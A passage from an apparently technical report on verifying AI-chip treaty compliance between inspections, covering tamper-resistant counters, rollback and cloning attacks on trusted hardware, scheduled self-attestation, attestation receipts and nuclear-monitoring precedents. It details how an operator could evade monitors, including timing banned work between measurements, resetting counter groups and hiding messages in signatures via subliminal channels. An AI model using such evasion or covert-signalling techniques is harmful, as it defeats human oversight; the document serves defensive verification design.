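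These figures are out of date, and newer TPMs have better counters. *NV Indexes*, a chapter on the TPM's permanent memory, explains that a TPM 2.0 counter is a 64-bit number. A new counter starts at the highest value any counter on that TPM has ever reached, so the operator cannot lower a count by deleting and recreating the counter. *OPTIGA TPM SLB 9672 TPM2.0* (2022), a datasheet for an Infineon chip, lists 51 kilobytes of permanent memory and no other limit on the number of counters. One TPM could easily keep a separate counter for each of the eight accelerators. But the error codes in Android's copy of the TPM code show that a TPM can refuse a write that comes too soon after others, so the reporting software would have to wait and try again.

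A TPM's "orderly" counters, which reduce wear by keeping their latest value in RAM, would be a poor choice for inspections. The code in Android's *NV Increment* forces a write to permanent memory only when the counter's lowest bits return to zero, and iPXE, an open-source program for starting computers over a network, sets the interval at 256 increments. After a sudden power failure, the TPM has to skip every number it might already have used, which could be as many as 255. That is more than ten days of hourly reports, so an operator might be able to blame a single power cut for missing reports that covered a whole training run. A treaty should require ordinary counters, which write every increment to permanent memory.

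Hardware also fails, and a replacement starts with its own count. TALOS, a system described in *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025), handles a similar problem when a program moves between machines. It records the old machine's count as an offset and adds it to the new machine's counter. If a chip's counter failed at 5,000 and the replacement started at zero, the 300th report after the repair would be number 5,300. Inspectors would want to see the old counter before they accepted the offset.

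### What happened to Intel's SGX counters

Intel once offered counters to programs inside SGX. Cen and Zhang, in *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel Software Guard Extensions Platform Services* (2017), explain that a special Intel program, not the processor, stored the counts in a database and combined them into a tree of hashes. The program sent the root to a separate security engine in the computer's chipset. If the program lost its pairing with that engine, or found the database corrupted, it deleted every counter and started again.

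Matetic and colleagues found that each counter increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the model. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) reports an average of 60 milliseconds, and *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports 13 increments a second, or about 77 milliseconds each. The memory wore out after 1.05 million writes. Reaching that number would take about three days at four writes a second, two years at one a minute, and 120 years at one an hour.

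These counters would therefore have been fast and long-lasting enough for hourly verdicts, but they might have been too easy to delete. Removing the battery on the computer's main board or reinstalling Intel's software deleted all of them. After a reinstallation, the counter service also had to contact an Intel server before working again, which an air-gapped machine cannot do. Each counter had a unique identifier, so the operator could not pass off a new one as the original, but the operator could destroy the original in minutes and blame a technician.

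Intel has since withdrawn the counters from the servers that matter here. Intel's support article *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, last reviewed in August 2021, dates their removal from Linux to version 2.9 of the SGX development kit but lists them as still available on Windows 10. On Intel's forum, a support employee told a developer, Jangid__Mohit_Kumar, that Intel no longer supported them on any platform. The two accounts conflict over Windows but agree that the counters are unavailable on servers. The employee explained that servers, the largest market for SGX, generally lack the security engine that stored the counts.

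According to Intel's article, some cloud companies use a TPM for counters instead. The employee added that SGX never had a secure path to a TPM, so the operator's software has to carry messages between them. The TPM would have to sign each count together with a nonce, or the operator could replay an old reading.

### Two copies of one program

An operator can sometimes create two histories without rolling anything back. SGX lets the operating system start many copies of a program on one machine, and all of them can open the same sealed data. If that data includes a signing key, every copy can sign with it.

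Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined the designs of 72 SGX applications and found 14 that an attacker could exploit by cloning. Three of the 14 already used monotonic counters to prevent rollback. The counters did not prevent cloning because a program may compare its saved state with the counter only when it starts, so two copies started from the same state would both pass the check.

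In the example facility, two copies of a reporting program could both begin at 4,210 and each produce a report 4,211. The operator could let one copy observe the banned run and show the inspectors only the other's reports. Each copy should therefore take a new number from the hardware for every report. If one copy then signs 4,211, the other has to sign 4,212, and hiding either copy's reports leaves gaps in the numbering.

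Briongos and colleagues had also built a detector called CloneBuster, which a program uses to check for copies of itself. The program fills part of the processor's cache, a small fast memory that all the copies share, and measures whether another copy displaces its data. CloneBuster achieved F1 scores, which account for both missed copies and false alarms, of up to 0.99 out of 1, even with a demanding program running in the background. But it only detects copies running on the same processor.

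Cloning is mainly a danger for verdict software that runs on a server's processor. A verdict signed by the accelerator's own firmware is harder to clone if the key exists in only one chip and the chip runs only one copy of the firmware.

### Counts held by a group

Matetic and colleagues designed ROTE to avoid the slow SGX counters. Several machines store one another's counts in ordinary memory. When a program updates its state, its machine sends the new count to the others and waits for enough of them to confirm it. After a restart, the machine retrieves the highest count stored on the others, and the program rejects any saved state with a lower one. An update took only 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network.

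ROTE needs

*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

machines to withstand *f* compromised machines and *u* that do not respond. With one of each, it needs four. *Trust Management as a Service* notes that engineers consider this protection less robust than a hardware counter's.

| Counter | Speed | Lifetime | After a power failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time fuses | Depends on the chip | One increment per fuse | The count survives, though the last fuse may be only partly burned |
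| Protected flash | Faster than TPM or SGX counters, according to *CRISP* | Much longer than either | The count survives, but the processor must check the last write |
| Microchip security chip | Not stated | 2,097,151 increments | The count survives but may skip ahead |
| TPM, as Parno and colleagues tested it | 34–82 ms per write | About 100,000 writes | The count survives |
| SGX, as Matetic and colleagues tested it | 80–250 ms | 1.05 million writes | The count survives unless somebody removes the battery |
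| ROTE group | 1–2 ms | No wear from counting | Other machines supply the count, unless all are reset |

Rollbaccine, a newer group method, copies disk writes to another machine so that a program can recover after a rollback without changes to its code. Chu and colleagues measured a slowdown of at most 19% in most tests, but throughput fell by 71% in a mail-server test that constantly forced data to disk.

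*Pallas and Aegis* (Decouchant, Kozhaya and colleagues, 2026) deals with restarted and cloned TEEs together. Every TEE creates a new nonce when it starts, and the other members must vote to admit it. They admit only one TEE from each machine at a time, so an old clone has no vote. The system stays consistent even if an attacker crashes every TEE, but it may stop making progress.

Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025), in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, proved how many machines a group needs to keep a stored value both correct and available. If *k* machines may fail, *r* of those may roll back, and *b* healthy machines may restart, the group needs at least

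*n* = 2*k* + min(*b*, *r*) + 1.

With the example facility's 1,250 servers, a group could withstand rollbacks on 416 of them, or on 624 if no healthy server restarted. Keshavarzi and colleagues also found serious errors in some earlier methods for recovering after a restart, so a treaty should not adopt a recovery method without careful checking.

### When the operator owns the whole group

Like TriHaRd's clocks, these thresholds offer little protection when one operator owns every server. Matetic and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can defeat ROTE by resetting every machine to its initial state. If the operator could set up a new group, it could advance the new count to 4,210 in about eight seconds, at 2 milliseconds an update. It could then load the chip's saved state from day 0, which would match the new count, and have the chip write 2,160 clean reports. These reports would link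 correctly to the hash the inspectors recorded on their last visit.

ROTE's weak point is its setup because, as Briongos and colleagues note, it relies on a trusted administrator to establish the group. An operator who is also the administrator can reset the group at any time. If only the verifier can authorize a group, a reset leaves the facility without a valid one.

A group can also give up availability for safety. In one of the designs by Keshavarzi and colleagues, a server that has restarted never again responds to requests for the stored value. If the operator restarted every server, the group would stop instead of returning an old count. But a single blackout would also stop the group at an honest facility, and the facility's chips could not make valid reports until inspectors arrived.

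### A sealed box on site

The verifier could instead keep one member of the group for itself, in a tamper-evident box with its own battery. It would work as follows:

1. A chip writes a report and sends its number and hash to the box.
2. The box checks that the number is one higher than the last it has for that chip.
3. The box stores the number and hash, and returns a signed receipt.
4. The chip includes the receipt in its next report, and makes no further reports without one.

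If the operator restored the chip's memory to 5,289 after the chip had reached 5,529, the chip would submit a second report numbered 5,290. The box would already have a different hash for that number and would not issue a receipt. If the power failed before a receipt arrived, the chip could resend the same number and hash, and the box would return the same receipt.

Every update would have to go through the box, because under ROTE's ordinary rules the operator's own servers could confirm an update without it. Once the box is required, the servers add no protection against the operator, although they might still help an honest facility recover lost data.

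The box would need only 400,000 bytes to store an 8-byte number and a 32-byte hash for each of 10,000 chips, and hourly reports would bring fewer than three updates a second. Writing each update separately to memory as durable as the SGX counters' would wear it out in 105 hours, so the box could instead keep updates in battery-powered memory and write one combined hash to permanent memory each hour.

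Nothing would have to leave the facility between visits, but if there were only one box, its failure would stop every chip from reporting. If there were two boxes and either could issue receipts, the operator could show each box a different history. Three boxes would be safer if every report needed receipts from two of them. Any two pairs share at least one box, which would refuse a second version of the same report.

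## Prototypes and shipping AI hardware behind an air gap

Several parts of these designs already exist as working hardware or software. Their builders mostly designed them to defend against malware and dishonest cloud companies, but an inspector would have to rely on them against an operator who owns the building and everything in it.

### Devices that keep their own history

Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017) point out in *ERASMUS* that ordinary attestation misses malware that leaves before the verifier's request arrives, because the device examines itself only when asked. They propose that small embedded devices measure their own memory at set times and store the results for the verifier to collect later. In the example facility, the operator's banned training program would take the place of the malware.

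Each stored record has the form

*M* = (*t*, H(*mem*), MAC(*K*, *t*, H(*mem*))).

Here *t* is the device's clock reading and *mem* is the content of its memory. The last item is a *message authentication code*, a short tag that only somebody with the secret key *K* can compute. The device and the verifier share this key, so the verifier could forge records. Digital signatures, which the design also allows, would be better for two governments in a dispute, although each measurement would then require more computation.

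The device keeps its records in unprotected memory. Malware can delete or reorder them, but it cannot produce a valid tag for a false one, and a missing record is itself a sign of trouble. To save space, the device reuses a fixed number of slots. With hourly records and visits every 90 days, an accelerator would need 24 × 90 = 2,160 slots. If the operator delayed the inspectors until day 100, the newest 240 records would overwrite those from the first ten days. A treaty should therefore require many more slots than the schedule needs.

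A predictable schedule also lets the operator avoid detection. If an accelerator measures itself every hour, the operator can run banned work for 50 minutes, clear it away, and pass every measurement. Carpent and colleagues suggest irregular intervals, which the device calculates from its secret key so that nobody else can predict them. Suppose all gaps between zero and two hours were equally likely. If the operator ran banned work for ten minutes straight after a measurement, there would be a one in twelve chance of overlapping the next one. Over 30 such runs, the chance of at least one overlap is about 93%. But their formula also lets the designer set a minimum gap, and the operator could safely run and clear away banned work within that time after every measurement.

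The records are reliable only if malware can't change the device's clock. Suppose malware enters at 9:30 and the device records it at 10:00. The malware deletes that record, sets the clock back to 9:30 and leaves. Half an hour later the clock reads 10:00 again, and the device makes a clean record for that time. The malware then returns and sets the clock to the true time, 10:30, so the history looks complete. Carpent and colleagues prevent this on one of their two test devices by leaving out the wire through which software could write to the clock. They don't claim to protect against physical tampering, however, and the operator of a data center has 90 days alone with the hardware.

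In their tests, a device could hand over stored records much faster than it could measure its memory to create a new one. On a 1-gigahertz development board, measuring 10 megabytes of memory took 285.6 milliseconds, while handing over stored records took 0.015 milliseconds. On a processor running at 8 megahertz, measuring 10 kilobytes took about seven seconds. The slower processor needed 13% more registers and 14% more lookup tables than the unmodified design, the same increase as for attestation on request.

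Hashing time grows in proportion to memory size. At the development board's speed, hashing the 80 gigabytes on an Nvidia H100 would take about 38 minutes. An accelerator could hash far faster, but the verifier could not check the result against an expected hash, as it can for a fixed program, because a working accelerator's memory changes constantly. An AI chip could use the schedule and stored records from ERASMUS, but it would need some other way to examine its workload.

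It would also need a rule for interruptions. Carpent and colleagues let a busy device abandon a measurement and try again before a longer window ends. They warn that malware could abandon every measurement, or falsely claim that urgent work forced the device to do so. A military operator could make the same excuse, and inspectors would have trouble disproving it.

*SeED* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and Zeitouni, 2017) also has the device start its own attestation, mainly to stop attackers from swamping it with fake requests. The paper acknowledges that this is hard to do securely, because a possibly malicious device has to begin the process. An inspector would face the same difficulty with any chip that reports on a schedule.

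### A token that challenges the server on site

The latest time a stored history could have been written can be established only when something leaves the building. One prototype, designed for a server behind a data diode, uses a small device sent inside to challenge the server and a camera to bring the answer out.

The prototype is meant for a sealed server room where several hospitals might train a model on their combined patient records. A data diode lets data enter but not leave until the training ends, when somebody reverses it. The hospitals want to know what software the server is running before they release the key to their data. Ordinary attestation doesn't work here because it requires messages in both directions.

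The verifier's agent is a USB Armory Mk II, a computer the size of a memory stick. It works as follows:

1. Before shipping, the token derives a set of keys from a random value and a master secret built into its processor. The verifier keeps the random value and the keys. The token keeps only a hash of the random value.
2. The token travels to the server room in a tamper-evident envelope, and staff there restart it.
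3. The verifier sends the random value and a nonce in through the diode. The token checks the value against its hash and derives the keys again.
4. The token asks the server's TPM for a new signing key, for proof that the key belongs to that TPM, and for a signed report on the software that the server has loaded. The nonce goes into each request.
5. The token encrypts and signs a transcript of the exchange and sends it out over a one-way channel, such as a camera in the server room or a second diode.

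The verifier can then check the TPM's signatures and the nonce itself. If it sent the nonce at 10:00 and received the transcript at 10:05, the TPM signed its report between those times, and an inspector in the room could establish no more than that. The token could repeat the exchange every day between visits if the operator accepted an outgoing camera link. A live camera in a classified building sounds much harder to accept than a 32-byte hash, though the camera could be pointed at the token alone.

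In an earlier version of the design, the token output only a 16-byte tag, computed from the nonce and a secret that would be erased if anyone tampered with the token. The tag is 32 characters on paper, short enough for a security officer to copy by hand. However, the token kept losing its secrets when its power supply fluctuated, and its circuit board has no connection for a backup battery. A short tag also requires the verifier to trust the token completely. The full transcript is larger, but it contains the TPM's own signatures, which a corrupted token cannot forge.

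This reduces the trust that the verifier has to place in the token, but the design makes many other assumptions:

- A reviewer whom the verifier trusts has inspected the server room at the start and certified which TPM is inside.
- The room reveals any later break-in, and the server's keys erase themselves if one occurs.
- The TPM protects its keys, and nobody interferes with the wiring between it and the processor.
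- The envelope shows whether anyone has opened it, and nobody can extract the token's master secret.
- Restarting the token removes any malicious program.
- Nobody takes over the server's software after the TPM has measured it.

The design also assumes that the server room's owner fears damage to its reputation and punishment in court. Neither threat would deter a state hiding a military program. The design's assumption that the room reveals break-ins makes little sense when the suspected intruder is the owner, so inspectors would need their own seals and cameras.

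A security analysis of the token found two weaknesses that could let someone with unsupervised physical access take control of it. One occurs during startup, when the processor checks the program's signature and loads the program into memory. The protections against tampering begin only once the program is running, so an attacker could change it before then. The supplier confirmed this weakness and suggested a second-stage bootloader small enough to fit in the processor's internal memory, but that memory holds only 128 kilobytes, too little for this kind of software.

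The other weakness appears while the program runs. The token encrypts its external memory, which hides the contents but does not prevent changes. A checking circuit looks for changes by reading one small piece at a time, and it cannot cover the areas where a program keeps its working data. An attacker connected to the memory's wiring could change those areas, or feed the checker false values while it reads. The case for both attacks rests on the hardware's design, and the analysis includes no demonstration of either. Both would take time and conspicuous tools, so they should be difficult in front of a camera but easier on a token left unwatched in the operator's building for 90 days.

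Cutting the power removes an injected program, and a token in transit does not hold the random value it needs to recreate its keys. However, the server's owner might reasonably ask to examine the token before plugging it in, and could then swap it for a copy. The proposed defense is a pattern of glitter nail polish on the circuit board, which the verifier records in advance and looks for through the camera.

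For a treaty, the age of the TPM's measurements may matter more than any of this. They mostly date from the server's last startup, which may have been a year ago. Some processors can restart and measure their main software without restarting the whole machine, which would make a newer measurement available to the token. That measurement would have to include the verifier's nonce to show that it was made after the request. Even then, it would describe the server's software, not what its eight attached accelerators had been computing.

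The working code is also less complete than the design. The token's program can challenge a TPM and produce a transcript that another program can verify, but it used a test value in place of the token's master secret, and the program for deriving keys before shipment did not exist. The server also acted as the outside verifier, so the demonstration did not test sending data through a diode and back through a camera. The demonstration is good evidence that a small device can carry out and record the exchange, but it provides no evidence yet of how the system would perform in a hostile facility.

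### What current processors and accelerators sign

An accelerator could in principle answer the inspector's nonce itself. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential-computing mode, which protects the data and programs on the chip from the rest of the machine. In this mode, the H100 can sign a report on its firmware and settings, along with a 32-byte nonce from the software that requested the report. The report has no field for a trusted time, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as any other nonce exchange.

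Checking the report takes three kinds of outside information:

- *The manufacturer's root certificate.* The verifier uses it to confirm that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. It seldom changes, so an inspector can bring a copy.
- *Reference measurements.* These files list the correct values for each version of the driver and firmware. They remain useful until the facility installs a different version.
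- *Certificate status.* A signed answer from an online service shows whether the manufacturer has revoked a certificate. It carries the time of issue and can carry an expiry date, so it is the first of the three to go stale.

A facility that wanted to check its own chips every day would need a regular supply of new status answers. Inspectors would not, because only the nonce has to be present when the chip signs, and they can take the signed report home and check everything else there. If the treaty forbids them to remove the report, they can bring a laptop with the files needed to check it on site, including a status answer from the previous day. That answer could also serve as an epoch marker, because the operator cannot predict the service's signature.

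Intel's TDX, a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine, offers something similar on server processors. Its signed report, called a quote, has 64 bytes for data from the software inside. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) describes one use for this field, in which the software fills it with a 64-byte hash of a 32-byte nonce, its new public signing key and a few other values. This ties the key to both the nonce and the measured software. To check a quote, a verifier needs Intel's certificate chains and revocation lists, the identity of the component that signs quotes, and a list of which firmware versions are up to date. Intel usually makes that list valid for about 30 days, so a copy that inspectors left on day 0 would be long out of date by day 90.

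Neither kind of report solves the problem of time between visits. Tsyrulnikov warns that changes in the processor's frequency can affect the counter that software inside TDX can read. Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE for its cloud, takes the time from the host machine, so an operator who controlled the host could set the date.

The H100's report also omits the workload. It covers the chip's firmware and configuration, which a banned training run doesn't change. The operator can also reset the chip to turn off confidential mode, train any model, and turn the mode back on before the inspectors arrive. A report signed on day 90 with the inspectors' own nonce would be genuine, correct and new, but it would contain no information about day 50.

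### Attested Inference Receipts

Tsyrulnikov's draft proposes a signed record of what a model did. An *Attested Inference Receipt* covers one inference, meaning one request to a model and its response. Software inside a TEE signs it when the response is complete. The receipt contains:

- hashes of the model, the request and the response
- a hash of the TEE's attestation report, and the measurements from that report
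- a random identifier, a sequence number and the time
- if the verifier supplied one, a nonce of 8 to 64 bytes.

Of these projects, receipts are the closest to the signed verdicts in the example, but a receipt records an event without indicating whether it broke a rule. The format also covers running a model but not training one. To adapt it, a designer would have to replace the request and response with a finding about the chip's workload, which would also reduce the volume of data. A receipt is usually under a kilobyte, but a facility that answered 1,000 requests a second would produce up to 7.8 terabytes of them in 90 days, compared with 4.3 gigabytes for the hourly log.

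Tsyrulnikov is unusually frank about what receipts do not prove, and most of the limits concern time. The verifier can reject an identifier that it has seen before, but this does not help with old receipts that have never left the facility. The date check is

now − maximum age ≤ time in the receipt ≤ now + clock error.

This improves on the plain timestamp check by rejecting dates too far in the future. However, it would have to accept receipts up to 90 days old to cover the facility's oldest ones, and the software that signs each receipt also supplies its date. If that software is compromised, it can put any date on a receipt, including one prepared in advance. Tsyrulnikov therefore says that a receipt without a nonce can show "recentness" but not freshness.

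A nonce is stronger, but it proves freshness only to the party that issued it. An auditor who sees the receipt later cannot tell when the nonce was created. This matters for a treaty because the verifier may have to convince other governments. The verifier could give them a hash of each nonce on the day of issue and reveal the nonce in a dispute. They would then know that the verifier had not chosen the nonce afterward to match a convenient receipt.

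The sequence number offers little help because it resets whenever the software restarts. Suppose one session produces receipts 1 to 5,000. The operator restarts the software, does something banned that produces receipts 1 to 800, deletes them all, and restarts again. The inspectors see two sessions, each without a gap, and no sign of the one in between. Tsyrulnikov tells verifiers not to treat the number alone as evidence of freshness or a way to detect replay. A TPM's permanent counter or its record of restarts would expose this trick.

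The TEE usually produces the attestation report behind a receipt when the software starts. A valid receipt therefore shows that a key belonging to measured software signed it, but not that the inference took place when the TEE made that report. A facility could request a new attestation report with a new nonce for each session, but the timing of individual receipts within the session would still depend on the clock.

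For auditors who arrive later, Tsyrulnikov recommends an outside log that adds its own signature and time to each receipt. This would show the latest time the receipt could have been created, much as a daily hash from the facility would. The log cannot show when the inference ran or whether any receipts were never submitted. Detecting missing receipts would require further rules, such as compulsory submission and counters that never go backward. Tsyrulnikov also mentions epoch markers for cases where the verifier distrusts the clock, but leaves the details to a future version of the draft.

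The receipt format does not cover accelerators. On a machine with an H100, the receipt covers only the TEE on the server's processor, and Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting it as evidence that the accelerator was in confidential mode. A verifier can obtain the accelerator's report separately, but the receipt does not link to that report.

Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, has working software, which it tested on three cloud platforms in February 2026. The software produced valid receipts on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, on a Google machine with Intel TDX, and on a Google machine that also had an H100. Only the Nitro version completed the full check that ties the signing key to the attestation report named in the receipt. The two Google versions split this evidence between separate documents, so under the draft's rules their receipts cannot prove that they came from a TEE.

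The company also supplies 19 test receipts, 17 of which a verifier should reject, including one with an old date and one with the wrong nonce. These tests can show that a verifier applies the rules correctly, but not what happens when a host changes the clock or withholds receipts for three months. The draft is one person's proposal and expires on 6 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

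### What the example facility could do in December 2026

Using equipment already on sale, inspectors at a facility with 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers could bring a nonce on day 90 and have every accelerator sign it along with its firmware measurements. They could have every server's TPM do the same, and read its clock and restart count. If the servers worked in parallel, this might take only minutes, and the inspectors would know when each signature was made.

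A record of the previous 89 days would require new software but perhaps no new chips. A program in a TEE on each server could examine the accelerators every hour, link its records by hash, and number them with the TPM's permanent counter. Once a day, it could add a nonce from outside and send out a 32-byte root. These steps are ordinary, but a finished product that performs them is probably not available, and the operator would have to agree to the daily traffic.

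| Task | Available equipment | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Date a firmware report from each accelerator on day 90 | H100 attestation, with the inspector's nonce and watch | Any information about earlier days |
| Date a report on a server's software between visits | TPM, hardware token and a one-way camera link | Finished software, and protection for the token |
| Put hourly records in order and reveal gaps | TPM counter and a TEE on the server | Software that combines them |
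| Date those records to within a day | Any way to carry a nonce in and a hash out | The operator's permission |
| Have the accelerator sign a verdict on its own workload | Firmware signing in the H100 | A workload finding and a trusted time in the signed report |

The last row is the serious gap, because a program on the server can report only the work it can detect. If the operator moved 500 accelerators to servers without the program for ten days, those accelerators could return and sign normal firmware reports on day 90. The log on their usual servers should show that they were absent, and the inspectors could then demand an explanation. But if the operator could feed the program false information about which accelerators were present or what they were doing, the log would contain a false finding even though its date was accurate.

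Inspectors could reduce this risk by sealing the accelerators into their servers and watching the racks with cameras. They would then depend partly on the seals and cameras, which would have to last the 90 days between visits and show whether the operator had opened or replaced them.

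## Field experience from nuclear monitoring

For decades, nuclear inspectors have left seals, cameras and other instruments in buildings run by governments they have reason to doubt. Inspectors under an AI treaty could use much of this equipment on server racks, and could also learn from what happened when a government kept the recordings.

### Data that host and monitor can both trust

Much of the theory comes from Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that also builds monitoring equipment. Simmons worked on a problem raised by plans to ban all nuclear tests. One state, the *monitor*, would place seismometers on the territory of another, the *host*, to detect underground explosions. The host would want to read everything the instruments sent, in case they were also being used to spy. The monitor would want to know that the host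 had not replaced the record of an explosion with one from a quiet period.

An ordinary cipher, in which one key both encrypts and decrypts, cannot let the host country read the messages and also prevent it from forging them. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives the example of a 48-bit reading followed by 16 zeros, all encrypted together. A host that made up an encrypted message without the key would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting the 16 zeros right. But the host needs the key to read the real messages, and the same key would let it forge them. The best compromise is to give the host each key just after the message that used it has left the country, which means the host cannot read a message before it goes out.

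A cipher with two keys removes the conflict. The instrument encrypts with a secret key, and the host receives a different key that can only decrypt. The host can then read each message before forwarding it but cannot forge one. Digital signatures give an AI facility the same protection, since the operator can read and check a chip's compliance report but cannot forge it.

The host still has to worry about messages hidden in the signature itself. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of this risk to 1978, when the United States was considering a way to show the Soviet Union how many Minuteman missiles it had in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. The Soviet Union would have needed signatures that the United States could not forge. Simmons realized that such signatures could carry extra information that the United States, as host,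 would not notice. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000.

A signature scheme published by Taher ElGamal shows how this works. To sign a message *m*, the signer picks a random number *r*, computes

*x* = *w*^*r* (mod *p*),

and finds the *y* for which

*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1).

The secret key is *u*, the numbers *p* and *w* are public, and the signature consists of *x* and *y*. If the signer uses a secret message in place of the random *r*, the signature still passes every check. An accomplice who knows *u* can solve the second equation for *r* and read the secret message, which can be as long as the open message. ECDSA, a common modern signature scheme, allows the same trick.

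A security officer at a classified data center would therefore have reason to distrust outgoing signatures, especially from chips that a foreign company designed. It helps if each chip generates its own key and never outputs it, because then nobody outside should know *u*. Releasing only a daily hash of all the chips' records would also help, because no single chip could set that hash to a chosen value without access to the other 9,999 chips' records.

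*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) announced a complete solution after nearly two decades of work at Sandia. The data pass through two or more authentication channels in series, with each party supplying one. Each party has to trust only its own contribution, none of the data have to be kept secret, and a forgery would require all the parties to collude. The parties can also convince outside arbiters that the data are authentic, which matters if one government accuses another. But Simmons assumed that the instrument worked and that only its data could be tampered with, so the solution would not stop an operator from feeding a chip false information about its workload.

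Simmons listed retransmission of old data among the threats. In *The Practice of Authentication* (Simmons, 1986), authenticating a message includes checking that it does not repeat one the receiver has already accepted. This check works well if the monitor receives data continuously and so has every earlier message for comparison. If the facility is air-gapped, the monitor may have no earlier messages, in which case the message itself must contain something that changes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) specifies a counter or a time value for this purpose.

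### The test ban's monitoring stations

By the late 1970s, Sandia had built the National Seismic Station, an unattended observatory designed to operate inside the country being monitored. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), the station divided its data into one-second blocks and sent each with a message authentication code. The data were not encrypted, so the host country could read them immediately.

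The circuit that computed the codes sat deep in a borehole beside the seismometers. It destroyed its keys if anyone tried to raise it. It changed keys automatically from time to time and held enough to last several years. Two 2,000-liter propane tanks could power the whole station for about a year.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its International Monitoring System is running, with about 300 stations and laboratories. Many governments must be able to check the data, and if they used a shared secret key to do so, any of them could also forge it. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (Draelos, 1996) therefore recommended public-key signatures at all critical stations.

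Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how stations that monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty sign their data. A security token at the station creates the signing key, and the station attaches a signature to each frame of data. The treaty's International Data Centre and the member states' own centers check the signatures. If a frame's signature is invalid, the International Data Centre leaves that frame out of its event detection. Commands sent to a station, such as an order to calibrate a sensor, also need valid signatures so that the host country can't issue its own.

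The stations' clocks generally follow the signals of navigation satellites such as GPS, which is a weak point. The data format has a field for when the clock last synchronized with them. Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* (2021) reports laboratory attacks on common seismic instruments and satellite receivers. The researchers obtained a receiver's username and password, and warned that an attacker with such a password could change or remove the GPS time in the data. The tests did not involve the treaty's stations, whose signatures should expose changes made after signing. A signature would not help if the host imitated the satellites with a transmitter near the antenna, because the station would sign the wrong time.

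Two other safeguards supplement the signature. The equipment sits in a locked vault or cabinet with an intrusion switch, and the seismic stations report the switch's state in the same stream as the data. Analysts also watch for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network.

The comparison is a good check on time. Waves from a large earthquake reach stations on several continents, and seismologists can predict the arrival times to within a few seconds. If one station's clock were a minute slow, it would record the waves as arriving a minute early. The host cannot predict earthquakes, so it cannot prepare a convincing record in advance. Each earthquake gives the station and the monitor an unpredictable value that neither chose. A chip's record of its own workload contains no such value unless someone brings in a nonce.

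A seismic station also sends data continuously, so the monitor soon notices if it stops. Stations that sample the air for radioactive particles email their results instead, and *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* describes a proposal to sign those messages using an existing email standard. Neither arrangement would suit a facility that sent nothing out for 90 days.

### Cameras and seals that wait for inspectors

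The IAEA's inspectors face delays much more like those in the example facility. They check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and other civil uses to weapons. Once they have measured a container of plutonium, they can rely on that measurement at later visits instead of repeating it, as long as seals and cameras show that nobody has touched the container. The IAEA calls this *continuity of knowledge*.

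The IAEA says it has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals in place around the world. Some send their data to the agency, while others store it until inspectors arrive.

| Equipment | What it records | Time without service | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin Minolta film camera, in use in the 1980s | About 7,000 pictures, one every 20 minutes | Three months | Sandia National Laboratories |
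| Portable digital camera | Up to 150,000 images | Up to 100 days on batteries | IAEA |
| Portable neutron detector | Neutron counts | More than eight weeks | IAEA |
| Electronic seal | Time, date and length of each opening | Two years on its main batteries | IAEA |

The 90-day wait in the example is routine for nuclear inspectors. In 2011 the IAEA tested each new unattended monitoring system at its headquarters for at least 90 days, the usual time between visits, and installed it only after it ran for a full period without failing. By comparison, the laboratory attacks on Triad's clocks lasted minutes. The makers of a treaty's clocks and counters could be asked to show that their devices pass the same test, preferably while someone tries to interfere with them.

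A camera can take pictures at intervals instead of recording continuously. Inspectors set the interval short enough to get at least two pictures if anyone moves the item, which also shows the direction of movement. If removing a fuel container took at least 40 minutes, a picture every 20 minutes would be just enough. The portable digital camera can store about one image a minute over its 100 days.

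Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012) describes the camera that the IAEA chose to replace its older digital models. The camera signs each image and then encrypts it, inside a housing that destroys the keys if someone breaks in. It keeps a copy on its own memory card, and a cabinet elsewhere in the facility stores more copies on separate devices with backup power, so a failed disk should not leave a gap. The copies offer less protection against the operator, because they are all in the operator's building.

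The simplest IAEA seal is a metal cap on a wire. Inspectors remove about 20,000 of these a year and take them to headquarters, where staff compare scratches inside the cap with earlier pictures. This shows whether someone has replaced the seal, but not when. The electronic seal sends a pulse of light around a loop of optical fiber every 125 milliseconds and, if the pulse fails to return, records when the loop opened and for how long. According to the IAEA, there is no known way to splice the fiber between pulses. The seal makes about 62 million checks over 90 days, but its log stays empty if nobody opens the loop.

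An ordinary quartz clock is good enough for this, as it would be for daily verdicts, unless the operator can reset it. The IAEA can send its remote equipment a command to set the time of day, and it requires authentication for all commands to that equipment. It also says that inspectors need a reliable time stamp on all data, and suggests using trustworthy clocks in trusted storage or a trusted time-stamping service. An AI treaty would face the same choice.

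Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers each likely diversion route with two independent devices that would not fail or be defeated by tampering in the same way. A seal and a camera are a better pair than two identical seals. An AI facility that has a clock would likewise gain more from adding a permanent counter than from adding a second clock of the same make.

### Keys and copied data in hostile buildings

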